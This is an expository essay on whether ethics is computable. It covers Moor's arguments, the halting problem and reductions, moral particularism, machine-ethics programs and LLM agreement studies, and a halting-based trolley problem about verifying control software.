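# Is ethics computable? The logical limits on moral judgement by machines

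## What it would mean for ethics to be computable

Ethics is computable if an algorithm, a finite list of mechanical instructions, could give the right moral judgement in every case. The question of whether it is computable takes its usual name from "Is Ethics Computable?", a 1995 article by the American philosopher James Moor in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. Its background is a branch of mathematical logic that began in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that for some precisely defined classes of yes-or-no questions, no algorithm can answer every question correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Later writers have used it to argue that machines cannot be moral, and that governments should tightly control autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision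 once someone has activated them.

Moor taught logic at Dartmouth College and, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* (2024), edited the journal *Minds and Machines* from 2001 to 2010. Twelve years after the *Metaphilosophy* article, he returned to his question in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). Among the obstacles people see to ethical robots, he discussed the lack of an algorithm: "Wouldn't a computer need an algorithm to do ethics"? Moor accepted, for the sake of argument, that no algorithm tells us exactly what to do in every situation. People still act ethically, so they have some way of reaching good decisions without one, and he saw no reason why a robot could not do something similar. Robots, like people, can be competent without being perfect, and computers often produce acceptable answers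 where no algorithm produces the best one.

Here, "algorithm" can mean either any procedure a computer can run or one that always gives the right answer. Digital computers do everything by running programs, so a robot with a human-like procedure for moral decisions would be following an algorithm in the first, ordinary technical sense, but not in the second. Moor therefore gave up the idea of an infallible machine judge but kept that of a fallible one, which is probably all that most builders of machines want. His argument also assumes that a machine could carry out whatever people do when they judge, and a reader who thinks human judgement goes beyond computation will reject that assumption.

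Much earlier, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) had cited the halting problem as proof that there are decisions no computer can make in every case, and then set it aside in two sentences. He wrote that humans seem to be under the same logical limit, and that computers would probably be better than people at predicting whether complicated machines would stop, if anyone seriously set out to do it. He took the remaining question, how human and computer decisions compare, to be a matter of evidence.

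The evidence needed to show that someone decides well depends on the standards for the decision. Someone who picks horses builds up a clear record of right and wrong picks, and if the record is good enough, nobody needs to hear the reasons. Observers often disagree about whether a career choice was correct, so the reasons for it count for more. Moor's example of a computer working under such "fuzzy" standards was MYCIN, a program of more than 200 rules that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. In 2007 Moor wrote that ethical decisions have fuzzy standards too. This matters more for computability than he acknowledged, because nobody can prove that an algorithm is right in every case unless every case has an answer that counts as right.

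Moor asked whether there are decisions computers should never make, and rejected three plausible rules: that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, that humans can make more competently, or that humans cannot override. Against the third, he imagined computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and an accident rate that soars whenever a human takes over. The only rule he accepted was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or how these rank against each other, because we have no further standard by which to check such a decision. This rule limits computers' authority and does not rest on a theorem. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone could enforce it, since values are intertwined with the decisions computers already make. A program that allocates hospital beds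 by weighing age against urgency contains a ranking of values, whoever chose the weights.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

To prove that no algorithm exists for a task, one needs a definition of "algorithm" precise enough to cover every possible algorithm. Turing supplied one by describing a simple machine. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At any moment the machine is in one of finitely many states. The rule for the current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

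A machine can check whether a row has an even number of strokes using two working states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even at the left end of the row. At every stroke it switches state and moves one square to the right. At the first blank square it stops, and the answer is yes if the state is Even and no if it is Odd. If one rule is changed so that the machine keeps moving right when it reaches a blank square in state Odd, it still stops on every even row but runs forever on every odd one.

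A function pairs each possible input with one output, and it is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Doubling a number is computable. The definition sets no time limit, so perfect play in checkers is also computable, by an algorithm that explores every path through the game. Moor quotes an estimate by Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, that this would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves and take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, deals with this kind of obstacle.

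A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. Whether a number is prime is decidable, since an algorithm can try all the smaller divisors. A class is semi-decidable if some algorithm eventually confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. An example is whether an equation built by adding and multiplying several unknowns has a solution in whole numbers. A program can try every combination of numbers in turn. It will eventually find a solution if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever, and someone watching the search can't tell at any point whether a solution is still to come.

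The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can compute. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because the informal idea of an algorithm has no precise definition to use in a proof. Very different attempts to make the idea precise support the thesis because they have all produced the same set of computable functions. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, point out that all known digital computers, networks of computers and standard quantum computers can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. They write that, for practical purposes, "algorithm" can be taken to mean source code in a language such as C or Java.

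Machine learning gives no way around this. Moor's 2007 article mentions training a neural network, or evolving a program with a genetic algorithm, as alternatives to writing a moral script by hand. Both methods still produce a program that runs on a digital computer, so any limit on all programs applies to the result.

Englert and colleagues give a short counting argument that most problems are undecidable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all programs into a single numbered list. Each set of finite strings poses the problem of deciding whether a given string belongs to it, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no numbered list can contain all such sets. There are therefore more problems than programs, and most problems have no algorithm. This is not evidence about ethics in particular, because most sets of strings have no describable pattern, and the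 questions people ask are a very unusual sample.

### The halting problem

Turing's result is more useful than the counting argument because it names a definite problem with no algorithm. The proof relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so that one program can take another as its input. Compilers and interpreters do this all day. It runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H which takes any program P and any input y and always answers correctly, after finitely many steps, whether P stops on y.
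2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H on the pair (P, P). In other words, D asks whether P would stop if its input were its own text.
3. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
4. D is itself a program with a text. Run D on that text.
5. If D stops, then H must have answered no for the pair (D, D). That answer means that D does not stop on its own text, so H was wrong.
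6. If D never stops, then H must have answered yes, because H always answers and the loop is the only way for D to run on. That answer means that D stops, so H was wrong again.

H is wrong whether or not D stops, so no such H exists. The argument does not depend on speed or on how clever the author of H was.

Any program offered as a solution must therefore fail on some inputs, and in fact on infinitely many. Englert and colleagues list the ways it can fail: it predicts that a program will stop when that program runs forever, it predicts that a program will run forever when that program stops, or it gives no answer. One can patch H by adding the correct answer for D as a special case, but the same method then produces a new D on which the patched H fails.

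The halting problem is semi-decidable, though. We can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. The only difficulty is with programs that never stop, because waiting can't confirm that they will run forever.

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, a computable translation of the known problem into the new one. Suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it will ever erase a certain file. Take any program P and input y, and write a new program Q that first runs P on y, with P denied access to the file, and then erases the file. Q erases the file exactly when P stops on y. Since Q can be constructed mechanically from P and y, the checker could be used to decide the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute,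 provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

To prove a class of moral questions undecidable by reduction from the halting problem, one has to start from an arbitrary program and construct a moral case in which the right answer is yes exactly when that program stops. It is easy to get the direction of the reduction wrong and describe moral deliberation as a program that might or might not stop. This does not prove undecidability, because decidable questions can be described in the same way. For example, a program can look for divisors of a number other than 1 and the number itself, stop if it finds none and loop forever if it finds one. The program then stops exactly when the number is prime, but primality is still decidable.

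### One case and all cases

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that handles every program, but it doesn't rule out a separate correct algorithm for each one. For example, a program could go through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and every exponent n from 3 upwards, and stop at the first combination for which a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. Until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, nobody knew whether this program would stop. Yet a correct one-line algorithm for answering that question already existed, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" had to be right. Wiles's proof showed that the correct one was the program that prints "no".

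Any finite list of questions, however long, is also decidable, because a table of the right answers is an algorithm, even if no one can fill it in. A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases.

It follows that no single moral dilemma is undecidable in the technical sense. If there is a right answer to whether a doctor should have told a patient the truth on a particular occasion, then either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives it. That program would be useless as an adviser, because we may not know which of the two is correct, and its output would include none of the reasons that Moor wanted to inspect when the standards are fuzzy. But its existence is enough to refute any argument that one hard choice is beyond the reach of algorithms. Such choices are hard for other reasons, such as conflicting duties or missing information.

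The theorem also allows an algorithm to be right about a great many cases. A program whose text contains no jumps, open-ended loops or calls to itself must stop, and a checker can easily verify that these are absent. Other tests identify many programs that run forever. Every such collection of tests leaves some programs undecided or wrongly judged, and how much that matters depends on which programs come up in practice.

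### Three different questions

People who ask whether ethics is computable may be asking about the moral verdict, the facts behind it, or a machine's future conduct.

In one sense, ethics is computable if a program can take a full description of a situation and return a moral judgement. Suppose a woman has promised her brother the car for Saturday, and that morning a neighbour asks for it so that she can visit her husband in hospital. Nobody disputes the facts, and the program would have to judge whether the woman may break her promise. Moor's question is about computability in this sense. Anderson and Anderson also use this sense in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* when they write that machine ethics, the effort to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, requires ethical decision-making to be computable.

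*Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008) presents a small program of this kind, written in the logic programming language Prolog. Its main rule classifies an agent's behaviour as wrong if the action causes something bad and the case is not exceptional. A case is exceptional if the agent was reacting to something that gave an acceptable motive and the reaction was proportionate. Given facts about five agents, the program classifies three as having acted wrongly: one who injured somebody over a gentle invitation, one who did so over a verbal offence, and one who lied in response to a valid accusation. It does not classify as wrong the behaviour of an agent who injured an attacker or one who lied to save a friend from a false accusation. If a fact is added that lying about the valid accusation would also save a friend's life, the program no longer classifies that lie as wrong.

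This function is certainly computable, but its programmers supplied the hardest inputs by specifying that damage is bad, which motives are acceptable and which reactions are disproportionate. In the rules, "not" means that the program has failed to prove the exception from its stored facts. With a short list of facts, the search for a proof soon ends. In a richer system, where provability is only semi-decidable, the search might never end, and then the program could never conclude that no exception applies. Lanzarone and Gobbo tentatively conclude that computer ethics hardly seems computable in general, though part of it may be. This is their judgement about how much of ethics one can formalise, and they do not prove that any part is undecidable.

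A result about the verdict also depends on where the moral problem comes from. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) distinguishes three ways to set it up. One can treat a moral theory as a general method for doing what is moral, as a method for solving a specific problem, or as the source of the problem, where the task is to do what the theory requires in its own terms. Using a theory as a general method requires being able to apply it to specific problems, which in turn requires being able to solve those problems as the theory frames them. For example, if a machine cannot work out which act has the best consequences, it cannot follow a theory that requires that act. Computing a theory's answer does not establish whether the theory is right.

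Even when a moral rule is trivial, the facts needed to apply it can be hard or impossible to determine. The woman with the car knows she should not lend it with faulty brakes, but she may need a mechanic to tell her whether they are faulty. Most practical uncertainty about right action is probably of this sort, and it usually comes from missing information, which computability theory does not address. The theory applies when all the information is available but the fact still has to be worked out from it, as when the right action depends on what a piece of software will do. In Englert and colleagues' central example, a robot has a moral rule that fits into a sentence, and the undecidable question is about a program.

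To certify an agent is to judge it from outside, before it acts. In the brother's case, this means judging whether he will keep to the speed limit all evening once he has the keys. In a machine's case, an inspector might receive the software of a self-driving car and have to say whether there is any situation in which it would run a red light. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a class of "moral machines" as Turing machines that meet two moral conditions, but does not claim that this is the correct definition. Certifying a machine then means determining from its description whether it belongs to the class. The paper also considers whether the class has any members. This matters because if the class were empty, an inspector could decide every case correctly by always refusing approval.

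An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. A machine with a flawless moral rule can still lack the facts it needs to apply it. It is easy to certify that a car that never leaves the garage will not run a red light, but doing so doesn't require solving any problem in ethics. Even so, a paper can move from one question to another in a single sentence. Englert and colleagues show that a robot cannot always check someone else's program, then apply the same theorem to the robot and conclude that the moral behaviour of AI systems may be hard to predict or verify. The mathematics is the same, but in the first case the robot is doing the checking and cannot compute the answer, while in the second the robot itself is being checked.

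*How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) models an action as a Turing machine. Since a Turing machine is also a decision procedure, the model treats doing something and judging it as objects of the same kind. The paper defines a good action as an arbitrary Turing machine and a bad action as a specific one, then argues that no machine can recognise a good action as good, while the badness of a bad action is decidable. These two arguments use different standards of decidability. The argument about good actions cites Rice's theorem, which concerns a single algorithm for sorting all programs. The argument about bad actions needs only some machine that gives the right answer about one specific program. Good actions are also decidable by that weaker standard, because a machine that prints "good" gives the right answer about any one of them. If the stricter standard makes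 good actions undecidable, it makes bad ones undecidable too, provided every action is one or the other, because an algorithm that picked out all the bad actions would also identify the good ones.

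## Whether there is a moral function to compute

Turing's theorem and related results show that no program computes certain functions that definitely exist. Some philosophers raise a more basic objection, denying that being moral means getting from described cases to verdicts such as "wrong" or "permissible", or that anyone could write down how good people do it.

A moral function exists only if each description has exactly one right verdict, which might be "either choice is fine". The description must therefore include everything the verdict depends on. If the woman who promised her brother the car has just heard that he no longer needs it, she may lend it to her neighbour. A description that leaves out this news fits two situations with different right verdicts. A program can answer "not enough information" if a fuller description would settle the matter.

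### Following rules and imitating people

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that ethics would be computable if it were merely a matter of following a code of conduct, but they deny that it is. The first of two ways they consider to make a machine behave ethically is to program the rules in, as in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, where the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. To obey this law, a robot would have to distinguish human beings from everything else, including decoys built to deceive it, foresee the effects of its actions, and rate those effects as better or worse. To illustrate the problem of rating effects, they imagine a robot looking after a child. The robot must compare the pleasure of a game with that of a sweet, and also consider the child's health and education. Programmers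 usually combine these values in a weighted average, with rather arbitrary weights.

The first two difficulties concern facts, and people have them too. A driver who can't tell whether a shape at the roadside is a person or an animal may not know what to do, but there may still be a right thing to do. The arbitrary weights are more troubling. The programmers may not know the right weights. But if no set of weights is better than any other, the right output for many choices is that neither option is better, and a program that always ranks one option above the other gets those choices wrong.

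Engineers could also let the machine learn from people. Génova and colleagues explain the method with a program that grades school essays. The program measures features such as spelling, readability and originality, while teachers pick the better essay in each of many pairs. The program then adjusts the weight of each feature until its grades agree with most of the teachers' choices, so nobody has to define literary quality. The Moral Machine, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone, and received 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. A program could learn weights from these answers in the same way.

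A machine that learned ethics from a survey would also learn the majority's prejudices, as Génova and colleagues object. People who want an ethical algorithm to be free of bias, whatever the public thinks, already accept that the majority can be wrong. Anyone who would exclude sadists from the survey is applying a moral standard before collecting any answers. This is a good argument against using a survey as the standard of right and wrong. But it doesn't support the view that there is no moral function, because the majority can be wrong only if there is a right answer.

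Génova and colleagues' deeper objection is that verdicts are only part of ethics. The Moral Machine offers two options, whereas a good person looks for a third that nobody listed and sees other people as individuals rather than as instances of a case. Génova and colleagues think that virtue ethics, which starts from good character, describes this best and resists being turned into rules or computations. Not everyone in the field agrees that it resists this, and *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a virtue-theoretic framework for artificial agents. Génova and colleagues do allow that robots may learn to do the right thing, which is all that Moor's question requires. A function can also return a plan of action in words, including one that nobody had thought of, instead of choosing from a list.

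### Moral knowledge without principles

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that moral knowledge is not codifiable, meaning that it cannot be written down as general rules that settle each case. He thought that applying any code mechanically, however subtle the code, would sometimes strike us as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes him as writing that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person".

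Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, gives a reason to expect codes to keep failing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. He calls this the holism of reasons and thinks it holds outside ethics too. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. In ethics, considerateness normally counts in favour of an action, but it gives us no reason to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow.

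The natural reply is to add exceptions to the rules. For example, a promise gives a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy answers that this process has no obvious stopping point, and that even a finished list would not be a reason. The absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise; it only allows the promise to be one. The full list only guarantees that it contains a reason. The difference between a reason and a condition that allows it to be one matters to a theory of reasons, but a programmer can ignore it, because a program needs conditions that together produce the right verdict, whichever of them are reasons.

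Whether the list ends is therefore the important question for computability, and holism leaves it open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of particularism reply that rules may govern how reasons vary from case to case. On their reading of Kant, someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

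Selim Berker argues that particularists need a stronger claim, that no finite expression gives the overall verdict from all the reasons in a case. He thinks this claim leaves them with no coherent idea of what a reason is. If "finite expression" covers computer programs, the claim would make the moral function uncomputable, since every program is a finite text. Dancy's examples don't establish anything so strong. A short clause can deal with the drug or the torturer, but showing that no finite set of clauses would be enough takes a different kind of argument.

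### From "not codifiable" to "not computable"

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue against autonomous weapons on the ground that none can exercise moral judgement, however good the technology becomes. Their first premise is that a machine follows instructions, so it can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable. Their second is that moral judgement is not codifiable. They spend most of their effort on the second premise and treat the first as fairly obvious.

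Purves and colleagues also object that a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, and they compare it to a sociopathic soldier. This objection doesn't depend on computability, because it would apply even to a weapon that always judged correctly. They do not call for an absolute ban on either ground. They accept that a weapon might make so many fewer mistakes than soldiers that using it would still be right.

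The first premise is much less obvious than they suppose. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is an algorithm that does arithmetic on billions of numbers, which its developers set by training it on text. Some models pick their words partly at random, but one can fix the random numbers in advance. The model gives a verdict on almost any case described to it, though no line of the program contains a moral rule. A machine can therefore give moral verdicts without a code in McDowell's sense, whether or not the verdicts are any good.

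One could reply that the stored numbers are themselves a code, as Génova and colleagues do when they describe the result of machine learning as "mechanical behavior according to a code of rules". The first premise then holds, because every program is a code. But the second premise now has to mean that no program gives the right verdicts, and McDowell's evidence doesn't show this, because it concerns principles that a thoughtful person might draw up and apply. The argument against weapons needs "codifiable" to mean the same thing in both premises, and I can see no meaning on which both are well supported.

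Most philosophers on both sides of the debate over particularism hold that two cases can differ morally only if they also differ in some non-moral respect. If so, the complete non-moral facts of a case determine the verdict, which is all a function requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such "supervenience functions" are not moral principles, because they include irrelevant details, run to enormous lists of alternatives and explain nothing. A moral function can therefore exist even if there are no moral principles.

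For descriptions of limited length, some program can compute the moral function, because any finite list of questions is decidable. A table of the right verdicts for all descriptions of 1,000 characters, in an alphabet of 30 symbols, would have more than 10<sup>1477</sup> entries and state no principles. A moral function may therefore be computable even if it cannot be codified as principles.

A particularist can avoid this result by allowing descriptions of any length. McDowell's claim then has the same form as Turing's: every proposed program gets some case wrong. Turing proved his claim by showing how to construct the case. McDowell has no such construction, and expects the next moral code to run into counterexamples because earlier ones have.

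A rule can also settle every case without being computable. "Press the button only if this program will eventually stop" is a perfectly clear rule, but no algorithm can apply it to all programs.

### Programs that give moral verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have done much to establish machine ethics as a field. With colleagues, they presented early theoretical foundations, based mainly on utilitarianism, at a 2004 workshop, and in 2011 they published a collection that grew out of a 2005 meeting. Both later co-wrote, with many others, *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which argues that researchers should state ethical theories as algorithms that turn a specific input into a precise judgement. Most theories of moral thinking are verbal and too general to predict much about particular cases.

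Their main example is the allocation of donated kidneys. A program might try to maximise the number of patients who receive a compatible kidney, but several allocations can achieve the same maximum with different recipients. Suppose the programmers break ties in favour of patients in better general health. When they test the program, they may find that it disadvantages poorer patients, because poverty often brings other illnesses. They then revise the rule and test again, until the principles fit people's considered judgements about cases. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

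The method can make progress even if no one knows whether a complete moral algorithm exists. But people decide in each round whether a result is acceptable, and if they share a prejudice, the principles and judgements may be consistent with each other and both wrong. Awad and colleagues also have a more ambitious goal for the formal side of the work, which is to find a consistent set of principles that covers all cases. The kidney example does not show that this goal is attainable.

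Blay Whitby's *Computing Machinery and Morality* (2007) mentions programs that already advise on patient care and entitlement to social benefits, and others that give ethical advice to medical professionals. His *On Computable Morality* (2011), a chapter in the Andersons' collection, separates the question of whether machines can do such work from whether they should. He adds that the two questions overlap, since conventional rule-based systems may be more predictable than other kinds of AI. People's use of these systems is good evidence that programs can produce moral advice, but weak evidence that the advice is right.

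Lanzarone and Gobbo combine rules with learning because the words in moral rules are vague. In an example they borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, one father tells his son that all men and boys must take off their hats before entering a church, while another takes off his own hat and says that this is how to behave. Either way, the son may be unsure what to do on a later occasion. A program has a similar problem if its rule mentions weapons and its facts mention only a gun. Lanzarone and Gobbo show how it can use one case involving a gun and a stored hierarchy of objects to learn a rule that also covers machine pistols. Whether the new rule extends to all "dangerous objects", including poisons, depends on another fact that the programmer supplies.

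Lanzarone and Gobbo doubt that computer ethics is computable in general because no finite set of axioms seems to capture it. But a theory can lack such a set and still be computable. Consider the theory, in a language whose only relation is identity, that there are infinitely many things. It has an axiom for each number n, that there are at least n things, and no finite set of axioms can replace them all. Yet a short program can list the axioms, and an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in the language follows from them. Lanzarone and Gobbo's remedy, learning from cases, is also an algorithm, so it could not help with anything that was uncomputable in the technical sense. They probably mean that fixed rules are not enough, which is a much weaker claim and a reasonable view about programming.

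In *Ethics in Computing*, an undergraduate thesis at the College of Wooster, Hale (2019) requires only that a program's verdicts match those of a moral theory, whatever happens inside the program. He argues that computable procedures can approximate utilitarianism and Kant's ethics closely enough for practical use, but cannot match them exactly.

One obstacle he gives is that expected utility may not exist. A utilitarian who is unsure how an action will turn out can average the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the utility x follows a Cauchy distribution, with probability density 1/(π(1 + x<sup>2</sup>)), outcomes between 0 and M contribute ln(1 + M<sup>2</sup>)/(2π) to the average, an amount that grows without limit as M increases. Negative outcomes contribute the same amount with a minus sign, so the average is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Another obstacle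 is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

Both obstacles come from the theories rather than the computer. If expected utility is undefined, the theory gives no verdict for a program to compute. Arrow's theorem rules out every method with the desired properties, computable or not.

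### Agreement with people

With language models, researchers can test machine verdicts on a large scale. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an early system called Delphi learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Later studies usually measure how often general-purpose models agree with people.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short scenarios from the ETHICS set of test questions, 100 for each of five kinds of moral judgement. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, and seven models judged the same scenarios under the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on between 88.3% and 88.9% of the items. Gemma 12B, the lowest of the other four, matched it on 78.5%. Pairs of human annotators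 agreed 88.1% of the time on average, which implies that all three were unanimous on only about four items in five and that a single vote decided the majority on the rest.

The annotators and the models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one set of items, annotators had to judge an excuse for not doing something and say what was wrong with it. They most often labelled the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of the time), while the three leading models labelled it morally wrong 57.0% of the time. In one item, someone asks a driver whether he should be paying cash at the toll booth, and he answers no, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked the theft as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what produced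 its answer. Still, two judges who agree for different reasons may well disagree on a new case.

Agreement also depends on the options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to the two original choices, which bears on Génova and colleagues' complaint about closed dilemmas. On a measure of exact agreement from 0 to 1, the model Mistral Large scored 0.33 over 156 dilemmas in which it acted as an adviser. Models agreed with people much more often when people chose one of the added options, mainly because both favoured compromises.

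None of these figures measures how often a model is right. In another of Machidon and colleagues' items, someone who sold a customer a nice truck claims to deserve good publicity from him. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not. The scoring counts this against the models, though one could easily think that the customer owes the seller nothing beyond the price. Machidon and colleagues say that the majority label is a point of comparison and not moral truth, and their five annotators share a broadly Central European background. A model with better moral judgement than the annotators would lose marks wherever it improved on them. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model had reproduced these people's opinions on 500 cases, which a lookup table could also do.

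Inconsistency can reveal some errors even without agreed answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' moral judgements change with the language of the prompt. If a model condemns an action in one language but approves of it in another, given the same facts, at least one verdict is wrong.

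## A trolley problem built from the halting problem

In their 2014 paper, Englert and colleagues argue against a hope common among promoters of autonomous weapons that engineers need only choose the right principles, such as the Geneva Conventions, and program them in. To build an example in which a machine has a clear and correct moral rule but can't always follow it, they used the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway railway vehicle that will hurt people unless somebody intervenes. They changed the story three times, each time removing one excuse for not doing the right thing.

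### The four cases

In the opening case, a trolley is running towards a group of children playing. You are at a junction and could switch it to another track, where it would severely injure some men at work. Englert and colleagues say that neither choice is absolutely right, though one may be a lesser evil, so failing to find a right choice is no special failing in a machine.

In the next case, the switch already points to an abandoned track where the trolley will slow down harmlessly. An infamous villainess stands beside it, ready to divert the trolley toward the workers, and you are too far away to stop her except by shooting her. But at that moment she is renouncing evil and will let the trolley pass, so the shot would injure her for nothing. There is now a better choice, which is not to shoot, but if her will is free, no information you could gather would let you predict what she is about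 to do.

In the third case, the future is no longer open. The villainess is already pulling the crank, but heavy rust has jammed the switch. She can't move it, so the shot would again be pointless, but you don't know about the rust.

In the last case, the railway repairs the switch and orders a fully automatic control for it. The engineer who built the control turns out to be the villainess, who says she has repented. Her software might still direct a train onto a track closed for the workers, perhaps on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. She delivers the unit in person with the complete source code, so nothing is hidden from the robot that detains her while it checks the software. If the software can never send a train onto a closed track, the robot must release her and let her install it. Otherwise it must keep her in custody. In a stricter version, she also promises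 that the software runs in linear time, meaning that it takes at most a fixed multiple of the length of its input, plus a constant, in steps. Englert and colleagues also mention a human guard who checks the code by hand, but decline to say whether a person could always get it right.

One of the robot's two choices is right by stipulation. The code determines which, and the robot has all of the code. The robot may also take as long as it likes to decide, since a limit on the detention would only make its task harder. Even so, Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm makes the right choice for every piece of software.

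The example treats releasing the engineer and installing her code as a single decision, when the sensible choice would be to release her and keep the old lever. This turns a technical question about code into a question about someone's freedom, which adds much of the moral drama but isn't needed for the theorem. Englert and colleagues also set aside the case of an honest engineer who has made a dangerous programming mistake, although their rule would keep her in custody too.

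### The proof

The robot needs to know whether the control software will ever execute one particular line, the command that sends a train onto a closed track. This differs slightly from the halting problem, because control software is supposed to run without stopping. Many programs contain lines that hardly ever run. Englert and colleagues mention pictures of the engineering team hidden in the Macintosh SE, and the Michelangelo virus, which became active only on a certain date.

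Without the promise of linear time, the proof would work like the earlier one about erasing a file. Software that runs a program B on an input y and then misdirects a train is harmful exactly when B stops on y. But such software may also hang before it does anything, which a railway would probably not accept. The promise rules that out, and it lets the robot run the software on any input and get a result within a known time. Proposition 10 of the paper shows that the problem is still undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a program A, a marked line in it, and a whole number c such that A stops within c·n + c steps on every binary input of length n, whether there is an input on which A executes the marked line.

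The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Take any program B and any input y.
2. Write a program A with B and y stored inside it. A accepts any string z of binary digits as input, and uses only its length, n.
3. Given z, A carries out the first n steps of B's run on y, counting as it goes.
4. If B stops within those n steps, A jumps to the marked line and stops. If the count runs out before B stops, A jumps to a different line and stops there.
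5. A runs in linear time, because it carries out n steps of B at a fixed cost per step. B may run forever, but A never follows it past step n.
6. If B stops on y after N steps, every z of length N or more takes A to the marked line. If B never stops on y, no z does. Some input therefore reaches the marked line exactly when B stops on y.
7. A program can carry out this construction for any B and y. If a checker could answer the question about every A, it would decide the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

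The promise removes endless loops from the software, but the robot still has endlessly many inputs to consider.

Step 5 needs care because keeping count also takes time. Englert and colleagues use a sophisticated counter from the technical literature. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) uses a simpler one for a similar proof. His machine has several tapes and counts by moving one square along its input tape for each step it simulates on another.

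Proposition 10 holds only for machines with more than one tape. Gajser shows that if a one-tape machine runs in linear time, and the constants in its time bound are known, an algorithm can convert it into an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. It is easy to decide whether any input takes a finite automaton to a given state, so the proposition would be false for one-tape machines. Machines with several tapes can compute no more than one-tape machines, but they can do it faster. Like them, ordinary computers can keep count efficiently, so the exception for one-tape machines doesn't help the robot.

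The robot can't always check the engineer's promise either. Gajser proves that no algorithm can verify, for every machine with several tapes, that it stops within n + 1 steps on inputs of length n, and the same is true of any looser limit. A fixed limit of five steps is easy to verify with a finite number of trials, because the machine can't read past the first few squares in that time. Similarly, if the switch software could take in at most 20 binary signals, the robot could decide by trying all of the roughly two million possible inputs. Any real control unit has finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time.

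### Holding the innocent and releasing the guilty

Suppose the engineer had delivered her unit in 1990, and its software ran one step of a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem each time it received a signal. If it ever found one, it would send the next train at the workers. The robot could have tested this software for years and seen only correct switching. To establish that the software was safe, the robot would have needed a proof of the theorem, which Wiles found four years later. But the software was harmless, and a robot that released everyone would have been right about this engineer.

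Harmful software is easier to identify, at least in principle, because harmfulness is semi-decidable. The robot can run the software on every input in order of length. It will eventually find a harmful input if one exists, but if the software is harmless, the search will go on forever.

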